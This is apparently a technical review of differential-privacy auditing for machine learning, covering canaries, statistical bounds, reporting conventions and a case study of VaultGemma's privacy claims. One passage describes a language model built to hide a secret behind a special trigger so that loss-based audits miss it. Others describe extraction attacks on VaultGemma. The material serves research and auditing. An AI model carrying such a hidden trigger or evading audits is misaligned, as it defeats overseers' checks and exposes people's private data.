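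Some programs also shuffle incorrectly, either by shuffling records only within a small buffer or by forming the batches first and then shuffling their order, which keeps the same records together. A search of public code on GitHub found the second error in 290 files, or 2.6% of those that both batched and shuffled, although these were projects without differential privacy. On Purchase data with a theoretical ε of 0.1, correct shuffling gave an audited ε of 0.09, a buffer of 1,000 records gave 0.29, and shuffling whole batches gave 1.00. Only the adversary who controlled every gradient could detect the whole-batch error. If the other gradients are nearly perpendicular to the canary's, changing which records share its batch doesn't affect the scores.

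### What the adversary knows about the other records and the settings

The adversary in the DP-SGD proof knows far more than a typical attacker. Nasr and colleagues describe this adversary as having access to every aspect of training except the random noise and batch selection.

An adversary who knows the other records can subtract their contribution from a sum. Suppose the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 1, the canary shifts the sum by 1, and the adversary's uncertainty about the other records adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. That uncertainty lowers the canary's μ from 1 to 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. A developer can't claim a lower ε on this basis, because differential privacy has to protect a record even from someone who knows all the others.

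Audits that train many models automatically give the auditor some background knowledge of the dataset. The non-target records are the same in every run, so the auditor can choose a threshold that suits that exact dataset. An attacker with only similar data would have to calibrate the attack on models trained on the similar data, and would probably make more errors.

Keeping the training settings secret may give only limited protection, since an attacker can try several possibilities. In the audit of buffered shuffling, the adversary didn't know the buffer size and tried 11 guesses. Some attacks do need the exact settings, such as the gradient attack under which Modi and colleagues' filter increased leakage.

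### An auditor who knows the secret and an attacker who doesn't

An auditor who plants a canary knows exactly what to look for, while a thief trying to extract a password from a language model does not. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, separate these two positions. In their extraction game, a training document has a public beginning and a secret ending. The attacker can send the model any number of prompts and must then produce a list of at most m guesses. Let κ be the highest chance of success for someone who makes m guesses without access to the model. If δ is zero, then

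probability of extraction ≤ e^ε·κ.

Suppose the secret is a random six-digit code and the attacker gets one guess, so κ is one in a million. At ε = 8, the bound on extraction is about 0.3%. Under the same guarantee, an auditor who knows the code and only has to decide whether it was in the training data could be correct up to 99.97% of the time. A high audited ε is therefore compatible with a very low risk of extraction if the secret is hard to guess. For a four-digit code, the bound rises to 30%.

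This calculation accounts for background knowledge through κ. An attacker who has read other training documents that paraphrase the secret can guess it more easily, and Che and colleagues count that advantage as prior knowledge rather than leakage from the canary.

The same reasoning limits what an extraction audit can prove. Suppose a developer claims ε = 2 and the auditor plants one of ten possible endings. The bound on the recovery rate is e² × 0.1 ≈ 74%, so recovering the ending in 70% of runs would be consistent with the claim. If the auditor had chosen from a million endings, the bound would be 0.0007% and even an occasional success would refute the claim, which is why auditors plant long random strings.

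Knowledge of the secret can also mislead an auditor who measures only the model's loss on the canary. Che and colleagues construct a model that gives the correct next token the same probability as a decoy at every position. The loss shows that the model has memorized the text, but after 20 tokens the attacker faces about a million equally likely candidates. Another model behaves normally on the canary but outputs the secret after a special trigger. A loss-based audit finds nothing, but someone who knows the trigger can extract the secret with one prompt. Che and colleagues demonstrated this with billion-parameter language models. The trainer must deliberately hide the secret in such a model, so the example matters most when the auditor doesn't trust the trainer.

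### Adding a record or replacing one

The value of ε depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined, even when the program, the adversary and the noise stay the same. Replacing a record can shift the gradient sum by up to 2C, where C is the clipping norm, while adding one can shift it by at most C.

In the earlier example of 100 steps with σ = 10 and every record in every step, μ is 1 under the add/remove convention and ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Under replacement, μ is 2 and ε ≈ 10. If an auditor swaps one image for another and finds an ε of 6, the correct comparison is with the replacement value of 10, so the result does not refute a claim of 4.4 for adding or removing a record.

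A third convention replaces the record with a blank one whose gradient is always zero. The dataset stays the same size, and the gradient sum still shifts by at most C. For Poisson sampling, this gives the same ε as adding or removing a record. Annamalai and colleagues used this convention in their shuffling study because fixed-size batches don't fit datasets of different sizes. If they had audited replacement and compared the result with an add/remove guarantee, the mismatch between conventions could have produced part of the gap.

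### Four estimates for the same adversary

The 2023 audit by Nasr and colleagues shows how much the statistical method affects the audited ε. The table gives the audited ε for the wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a theoretical ε of 8. In every case, the adversary saw all the updates and inserted a gradient canary.

| Limits on the error rates | Direct conversion to ε | Conversion through DP-SGD's trade-off curve |
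|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 3.63 | 5.80 |
| Bayesian | 5.07 | 7.09 |

Assuming a trade-off curve lets the auditor infer rare errors from common ones, as with the Gaussian conversion described earlier. With Clopper–Pearson limits, this assumption raises the estimate from 3.63 to 5.80.

The Bayesian method adds another 1.29. Clopper–Pearson limits hold at the stated confidence whatever the true error rates are, and the auditor must assume that both rates are at their upper limits. The Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution over the possible error rates and updates it with the observed counts. For zero errors in 1,000 trials, the upper Clopper–Pearson limit is 0.0037, while the Bayesian limit, with the prior used here, is about 0.0025. Nasr and colleagues caution that the two methods express different kinds of uncertainty and that it is unclear whether the Bayesian calculation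 gives a sound lower bound.

Assuming a curve can also change which claim the audit tests. In one shuffling experiment with a theoretical ε of 1, Annamalai and colleagues needed 1,000 observations to show that the errors violated the curve for Poisson sampling. This meant the program was not using Poisson sampling as claimed, but it could still have satisfied ε = 1. They needed 10,000 observations to refute ε = 1 itself.

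### Auditing with one training run

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) uses many canaries in a single training run instead of many training runs.

1. The auditor prepares m canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. The trainer runs the program once on the resulting dataset.
3. The auditor scores every canary, guesses "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.
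4. The auditor counts the correct guesses and finds the largest ε that the count rules out.

If δ is zero, each guess is correct with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), regardless of whether the other guesses are correct. The chance of reaching any given number of correct guesses is therefore no higher than the chance of getting that many heads in the same number of flips of a coin with this probability of heads. For example, 900 correct guesses out of 1,000 imply, with 95% confidence, that ε is at least about 2.0.

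Steinke and colleagues tested the method on a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 gradient canaries and an adversary who saw every update. At theoretical ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit certified lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 76% at ε = 8.

An idealized example shows why these values are so low. Each of 100,000 canaries has a score with Gaussian noise, and the true ε is 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Even with the best possible attack, the audit can certify an ε of at most 2.68, based on 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510.

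The auditor would prefer to guess only about the most extreme scores, because about 98% of guesses would be correct for the 100 most extreme, compared with 95% for the 1,510. But all the canaries share one training run, so the theorem has to allow for an algorithm that occasionally reveals many of them together. With these values of m and δ, that means allowing for 40 extra correct guesses about 5% of the time, which could explain much of the evidence from 100 guesses. Making more guesses reduces the effect of those 40, but the additional guesses are less accurate. Steinke and colleagues think real training algorithms probably don't reveal many canaries together in this way, but they see no general way to rule it out.

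When the adversary saw only the final model, using more canaries did not always strengthen the audit. A small number gave too little evidence, but the network may have lacked the capacity to memorize a large number. Adding ordinary training data also weakened this audit, although it had no effect when the adversary saw every update.

Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025) kept the same training procedure but used trade-off curves in the analysis. In a later reproduction at a theoretical ε of 8, this raised the audited ε from 3.57 to 5.18. As with repeated training runs, the improvement depends partly on the assumed shape of the curve.

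### Audits without extra training, and audits of Rényi divergence

Some recent methods, called zero-run audits, test an existing model without any extra training. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds. One compares the training records with similar data that the developer held back, and the other compares them with newer data and corrects for changes over time.

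These audits do not use coin flips to decide which examples go into training, as a valid one-run audit does. If the training texts come from 2024 and the comparison texts from 2025, an attack could tell them apart by the events they mention, even if the model had leaked nothing. The result's reliability therefore depends on how closely the two groups match or how well the audit corrects for their differences.

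Kim, Varshney and Alabi (2026), in *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning*, change the quantity they estimate. Many privacy proofs for DP-SGD limit the Rényi divergence between the outputs with and without the canary and convert the result to ε at the end. For two distributions P and Q and an order α above 1, this divergence is

D_α(P‖Q) = ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α] / (α − 1).

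Kim and colleagues' auditor trains models with and without a canary, records each final model's loss on the canary, and uses a small neural network to estimate the divergence between the two sets of losses. The adversary sees only the finished model, but training starts from weights chosen to make the canary easier to detect, as in the audit by Annamalai and De Cristofaro. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues report larger lower bounds on the divergence than earlier audits of this kind. They test only divergences of order up to 2, because the estimates become unreliable at higher orders.

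The method's simplest confidence bound subtracts ln(1/β)/(α − 1) from the estimate, where β is the permitted chance of error. At 95% confidence and α = 2, it subtracts 3.0 no matter how many models the auditor trains. A Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1 has a divergence of only 1 at α = 2, so even a perfect estimate would give a negative lower bound, which is uninformative. The paper also derives intervals that narrow with more data. Its results are not directly comparable with audited ε values, because the standard conversion from divergence to ε works only for upper bounds.

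### Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores

Many audits pick the threshold that gives the highest ε and measure the errors on the same scores, so the result is not strictly a valid lower bound. Dorseuil and colleagues measured the effect with simulated Gaussian scores, for which they knew the true μ. A 95% lower bound should exceed the true value in at most 5% of audits. With μ = 2, the usual procedure's bound exceeded it in 8.9% of audits with 1,000 scores from each dataset and 19.4% with 10,000.

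Valid corrections include choosing the threshold on separate scores, as Jagielski and colleagues did, and using limits that hold for all thresholds at once. Dorseuil and colleagues reproduced earlier audits and compared the original procedure with the best of these methods. One-run audits have the same problem when the auditor chooses the number of guesses after seeing the scores.

| Audit | Theoretical ε | Original procedure | Best valid method |
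|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, every update visible | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Nasr and colleagues, every update visible | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, last layer only | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, last layer only | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |
| Cebere and colleagues, housing data | 8 | 7.11 | 6.60 |
| Steinke and colleagues, one run | 8 | 3.57 | 3.1 |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues, one run | 8 | 5.18 | 4.39 |

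The differences overstate the bias, because the valid methods are too cautious. In the simulations, their bounds exceeded the true value in fewer than 0.5% of audits, although 5% would have been acceptable. The original values can still be good estimates of leakage, but they don't have the confidence level that the audits state.

The bias matters most for debugging, where it can cause false alarms. It may have contributed to the misleading ε estimate of 1.37 that Annamalai and De Cristofaro found in one repetition at a theoretical ε of 1. The shuffling study also chose its thresholds on the scores it evaluated, but the bias can't explain an audited ε of 12.7 against a claimed 3, because the observed errors were about 17,000 times rarer than ε = 3 allows and the audit used ten million observations.

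## How to report and read an audit's assumptions

Readers can interpret an audited ε only if they know which adversary, which guarantee and which statistics produced it. In their review of audit papers, Annamalai and colleagues found these details often scattered across several sections or missing. Several important papers, including one that Annamalai co-wrote, don't state their definition of neighbouring datasets, and some give no confidence interval.

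Annamalai and colleagues ask auditors to state the guarantee, the neighbour definition, the sampling scheme, the threat model and the confidence interval. They suggest putting these on an "Auditing Card", a short form like the "model cards" that developers publish with models on the Hugging Face website. The audits described so far show that readers need a few more details.

### Describing the adversary

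An auditor should state what the adversary observed and at which steps, because an audit that used every update can overstate what someone could learn from occasional checkpoints. The auditor should also say whether the audit used only part of the training, as the nearly tight 2023 audit with crafted images did. If the adversary saw only the final model, the auditor should specify whether it saw weights, probabilities, labels or text, because a lower bound obtained from probabilities may not hold for a service that returns only labels.

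Auditors should also report whether each canary was a record or a gradient, how many canaries there were, and how often they entered training. A canary that enters every step can't test the sampling. If hundreds of canaries are either all present or all absent, the audit measures the leakage of a group, which isn't comparable with a theoretical ε for one record.

The auditor should also list any changes to the training code, because an audit can't find faults in code that it bypasses. For example, a gradient canary added after the noise can't reveal faults in clipping, so the auditor should state exactly where the canary was inserted. The list should also include changes to the settings, such as using the whole dataset in every step or starting from specially chosen weights.

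The last part of the description covers what the adversary knew, such as the other records, the starting weights, the training settings and the batch lists. This knowledge can raise the audited ε above a correct theoretical value. In the earlier example of 10,000 steps with 1% sampling, publishing the batch lists raised ε from about 1.26 to about 13. An audit that used those lists could report an ε of 10 without exposing any error, because the guarantee of 1.26 assumes the lists are secret.

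### Describing the guarantee

Readers can't compare two ε values without knowing the neighbour definition and δ for each. Suppose a program adds Gaussian noise and has ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ when neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one record. The same program has an ε of about 11.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. If neighbouring datasets instead differ by replacing one record, its ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ is about 19.

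The unit of privacy that a guarantee covers may be one image, one document or everything that one user contributed. If a person contributed 50 images, the same ε guarantees them much less protection when the unit is one image than when it is everything they contributed. An audit should insert or remove the unit that the guarantee covers.

The report should give the theoretical ε, and the sampling scheme it assumes, next to the audited ε. If the program shuffles its data but the theoretical ε assumes Poisson sampling, the audit may refute the claimed ε even though the code does what the developer intended. The method of calculating the theoretical ε also affects how tight an audit looks. Abadi and colleagues obtained 9.34 or 1.26 for the same training run, depending on the accounting method. An audited ε of 1.2 would look loose beside 9.34 but tight beside 1.26.

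Annamalai and colleagues found that several papers present their results as tests of (ε, δ) when the method tests a whole trade-off curve. They recommend comparing the audited μ directly with the theoretical μ, where theory gives one, to avoid converting both to ε at an arbitrary δ.

### Describing the statistics

The number of runs limits the highest ε an audit can certify, so the auditor should report that maximum beside the result. With 200 models trained with the canary and 200 trained without it, the direct conversion at 95% confidence gives a maximum of only about 4.0, even if the attack makes no errors. An audited ε of 3.8 from such an experiment suggests that the attack was almost perfect and that the true ε may be far higher.

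Publishing the error counts lets readers check how much the result depends on a few runs. In an example from an appendix by Modi and colleagues on reporting conventions, an attack guesses "present" in 11 runs with the canary and one run without it. The uncorrected estimate of ε is about ln 11 ≈ 2.4, but the Clopper–Pearson correction reduces it to zero, whether the auditor made 1,000 runs on each dataset or 10,000.

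The auditor should state the confidence level and say whether the threshold was chosen on separate scores, since choosing it on the same ones biases the result upwards. In their DP-SGD experiments, Modi and colleagues found that using separate models often made the audit 3 to 10 times looser. Trying many training settings or attacks and reporting the best also biases the result upwards. Modi and colleagues avoided this by tuning on models that they then discarded.

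Finally, the auditor should report how they converted error rates into ε. Modi and colleagues use a small example to prove that the Gaussian conversion has no general justification for DP-SGD with random batches. A dataset holds a single record, 0 or 1. The program uses the record with probability ½, adds noise with standard deviation 1, and releases the result. The output is pure noise if the record is 0, and an equal mixture of pure noise and noise shifted by 1 if the record is 1. Every output is at least half as likely under the mixture as under pure noise. For two normal distributions that differ only by a shift, this ratio can get arbitrarily close to zero, so the program's trade-off curve can't be Gaussian.

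The choice of threshold changes the estimated ε even with unlimited data. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the true ε in this example is about 3.5. If the distinguisher guesses "1" whenever the output is above 0, the Gaussian conversion gives μ = 0.44 and ε of about 1.7. With a threshold of 4, it gives μ = 0.80 and ε of about 3.4. Modi and colleagues also construct a two-step program that produces the same pair of distributions when the first step is hidden, so the problem affects audits of the final model too. They publish their results with and without the Gaussian conversion, so readers can see how much the results depend on it.

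### Reading three audits of one model

A hypothetical model is trained with DP-SGD at a theoretical ε of 8. One audit gives 7.1 when the adversary sees every update, another gives 1.6 when the adversary sees the final model's answers, and a third gives 12.

Suppose an audit reports an ε of 7.1, and the auditor inserted gradients and used the same δ and neighbour definition as the proof. If this lower bound is valid, a tighter proof could reduce the theoretical ε of 8 by at most 0.9 for an adversary with the same powers. A proof that assumes the adversary sees only the final model might still give a much smaller ε.

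The result is also good evidence that the clipping and noise are about right, provided the canary passed through both. If this audit always found 89% of the true ε, it would report more than 8 only once the true value passed 9, so it would miss smaller faults. A step-by-step audit would also not test the sampler or whether the noise is independent.

We can conclude very little about the released model from the lower bound of 7.1. Lower bounds carry over only to adversaries who see more than the one in the audit, so someone who can only query the model might learn almost nothing or almost as much as the theoretical limit.

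The **audited ε of 1.6** applies to the released model. It means that the attack found a set of answers about five times as likely in one case as in the other. Anyone who has the weights or can obtain the same kind of answers could run the attack. A better attack might find a larger ε, up to the theoretical limit of 8, which allows a ratio of about 3,000.

The true ε for an adversary who sees only answers could be anywhere from 1.6 to 8, so the result doesn't show that the proof is loose, even for that adversary. It is also weak evidence that the code is correct. With 1,000 models on each dataset and the direct conversion, the highest ε the audit can certify is 5.6, which is below 8, so a program that added no noise would also have passed.

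The canary's risk may also differ from an ordinary person's. Auditors choose canaries that stand out, so many records probably leak less, but the 1.6 doesn't rule out a record that leaks more than this canary.

If the audited lower bound of ε = 12 is valid and tests the same guarantee, the claim of ε = 8 is false. The results of 7.1 and 1.6 don't change this, because the guarantee covers every attack, so one successful attack is enough to refute it.

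The reader should check that the audit and the proof use the same definitions before concluding that the code is wrong. In the Gaussian example above, replacing a record instead of adding one raised ε from 8 to 19, so an audit result of 12 under replacement would not contradict a guarantee of 8 for adding a record. A much smaller δ in the audit could also explain most of the difference. The adversary might also have had access that the guarantee excludes, such as the batch lists.

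Readers should also check an audit's statistical assumptions. To certify an ε of 12 with the direct conversion, an auditor would need about 600,000 error-free runs on each dataset. An auditor who only wants to refute a claim of ε = 8 would still need about 11,000. An audit that reached 12 with a few hundred models must have assumed a trade-off curve. The auditor should repeat the test on fresh models with a threshold fixed in advance.

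If the result survives these checks, the fault could be in the proof, in the code, or in a mismatch between them, such as code that shuffles the data when the proof assumes Poisson sampling. The 12 alone doesn't identify which, and it doesn't always mean that the released model leaks that much. If the attack used every update, an adversary who sees only the final model may learn less, but the developer no longer has a valid proof of how much less.

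### Common misreadings

It is a mistake to treat an audited ε as a guarantee. A developer who tells users that the model above "has an ε of 1.6" is giving them a lower bound on leakage, based on one attack. Users need an upper bound, and the only one available is 8.

It is also a mistake to treat the gap between 1.6 and 7.1 as room to reduce the noise. The gap combines the effects of hiding the updates, inserting images instead of gradients, and using a weaker attack. Only a real reduction in leakage would protect users against future attackers. If the developer halved the noise in the Gaussian example, the theoretical ε would rise from 8 to about 19. The audited ε might still look low, but the proof would rule out very little.

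Readers can also be misled when they compare two audits that are both called "white-box", because the audits may assume different adversaries. One adversary may insert gradients into every update while another inserts images, or sees only the final weights. If the first audit reports 7 and the second reports 4, the difference doesn't show that one training program is safer. Annamalai and colleagues in 2025 and Modi and colleagues in August 2026 replaced the label with the two axes described earlier: what the adversary observes and what the auditor inserts.

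These axes remove much of the ambiguity, but audits in the same category on both axes can still differ. For example, Annamalai and De Cristofaro's audited ε on MNIST nearly doubled when they started from pre-trained weights, although in both cases the canary was an image and the adversary saw only the final model.

### What the official guidance asks for

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), arranges the parts of a privacy guarantee in a pyramid. ε and the unit of privacy are at the top. The layers below include correct algorithms, security, access control, the threat model and how the data was collected. Each part depends on those below it, so a data breach can make a correctly calculated ε worthless.

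The draft warns that two guarantees with the same ε are not directly comparable if they have different values of δ or protect different units. It also says that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, while the effect of larger values depends heavily on the situation. This advice would prevent some of the mistakes above.

However, the draft uses "threat model" mainly to describe whom people trust. In the central model, people trust an organisation with their raw data, and the organisation adds the noise. In the local model, each person's device adds noise to their data before sending it. An organisation could correctly say that it uses the central model without saying whether outsiders see every checkpoint, the final weights or only answers, and these three cases need different audits.

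NIST published the final version in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), with revisions that it says made the draft's language more precise. In September 2025, it released a draft report on a community registry of differential privacy deployments (NIST, 2025). Such a registry would be a convenient place to record an audit's assumptions alongside the theoretical ε.

### How VaultGemma's developers reported its privacy

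VaultGemma is a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD and released in September 2025. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), describes the theoretical guarantee in detail.

| Item | What the technical report gives |
|---|---|
| Theoretical ε and δ | At most 2.0 and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Unit of privacy | One sequence of 1,024 tokens |
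| Neighbouring datasets | One sequence replaced with a blank |
| Sampling | Poisson sampling, with batches padded or cut to a fixed size |
| What the adversary observes | Not stated |
| Canaries | None |
| Audited ε | None |

The guarantee's unit is a sequence, which doesn't always correspond to one document. The developers packed documents into sequences, so a sequence can contain several short documents, and a long document can span several sequences. They also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the report warns that repeated sequences count as separate units under the guarantee.

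Repetition quickly weakens the guarantee. Under the standard rule for groups, k copies multiply ε by k and δ by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). If a passage appears in seven sequences, an ε of 2 becomes 14, and δ becomes about 2 × 10⁻⁵. At 13 copies, δ exceeds 1, so the rule no longer guarantees anything. A more precise analysis might give better values, but the ε of 2 doesn't describe the protection of widely copied text.

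Sinha and colleagues tested the model on about a million samples spread uniformly across the training sources. They gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and checked whether it produced the next 50. They counted a continuation as approximately memorized if it was within 10% of the original by edit distance. They detected no memorization, while earlier Gemma models trained without differential privacy all showed some.

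This is a useful test of copying, but a poor test of the privacy guarantee. If the samples were a random draw, finding no matches in a million would suggest that fewer than about three sequences in a million can be extracted this way, but it would reveal little about the most exposed sequences. The test could also miss a serious privacy fault. If someone without access to the model has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing a continuation, then, ignoring δ, an ε of 2 allows someone with access a success rate of about seven in a billion, and an ε of 8 allows about three in a million. A test of a million samples could easily find nothing in either case.

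The report doesn't describe the test's adversary, but the method implies one who knows the start of a training passage, sees only generated text and inserts nothing into the training data. Because Google published the weights, real attackers can also calculate the likelihood the model assigns to any text, which the test didn't use.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026), Diwan, Wang and Alabi repeated the extraction test on text that VaultGemma was more likely to have memorized. They used 14,460 passages that each appeared at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of the continuations exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained without differential privacy. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

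In one case, the model received the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string of 40 characters, and produced the second half. It could not plausibly have guessed those characters, so it had almost certainly learned the string from its training data.

Diwan and colleagues had no access to that data, so they couldn't check how often each passage appeared in it. They note that their findings are consistent with a guarantee for single records, since they deliberately chose repeated text for the test. They also prompted the model 200 times for contact details and twice obtained information that matched real people, but they don't treat this as calibrated evidence of memorization.

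The two extraction tests are therefore consistent with each other and with the theoretical ε, but they give very different impressions to someone who reads only the headline results. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* product page describes the training method as a way "to prevent memorization and leaking of training data examples". The guarantee doesn't support such a broad statement for passages repeated many times.

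*Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), a later talk by one of the developers, sets out a threat model for private fine-tuning in which the aim is to protect a particular fine-tuning dataset from extraction attacks. This identifies the data at risk and the attacker's goal, but an auditor would also need to specify the attacker's access to the model and its training history.

A canary audit could have tested VaultGemma's noise and clipping much more directly. The one-run method of Steinke and colleagues avoids having to train the model hundreds of times, which would be impractical. When the auditor could see every update, the method certified that ε was at least 3.5 on CIFAR-10, where the theoretical ε was 8. If it worked as well on a language model, it would expose a program whose ε was reported as 2 but was really 8.
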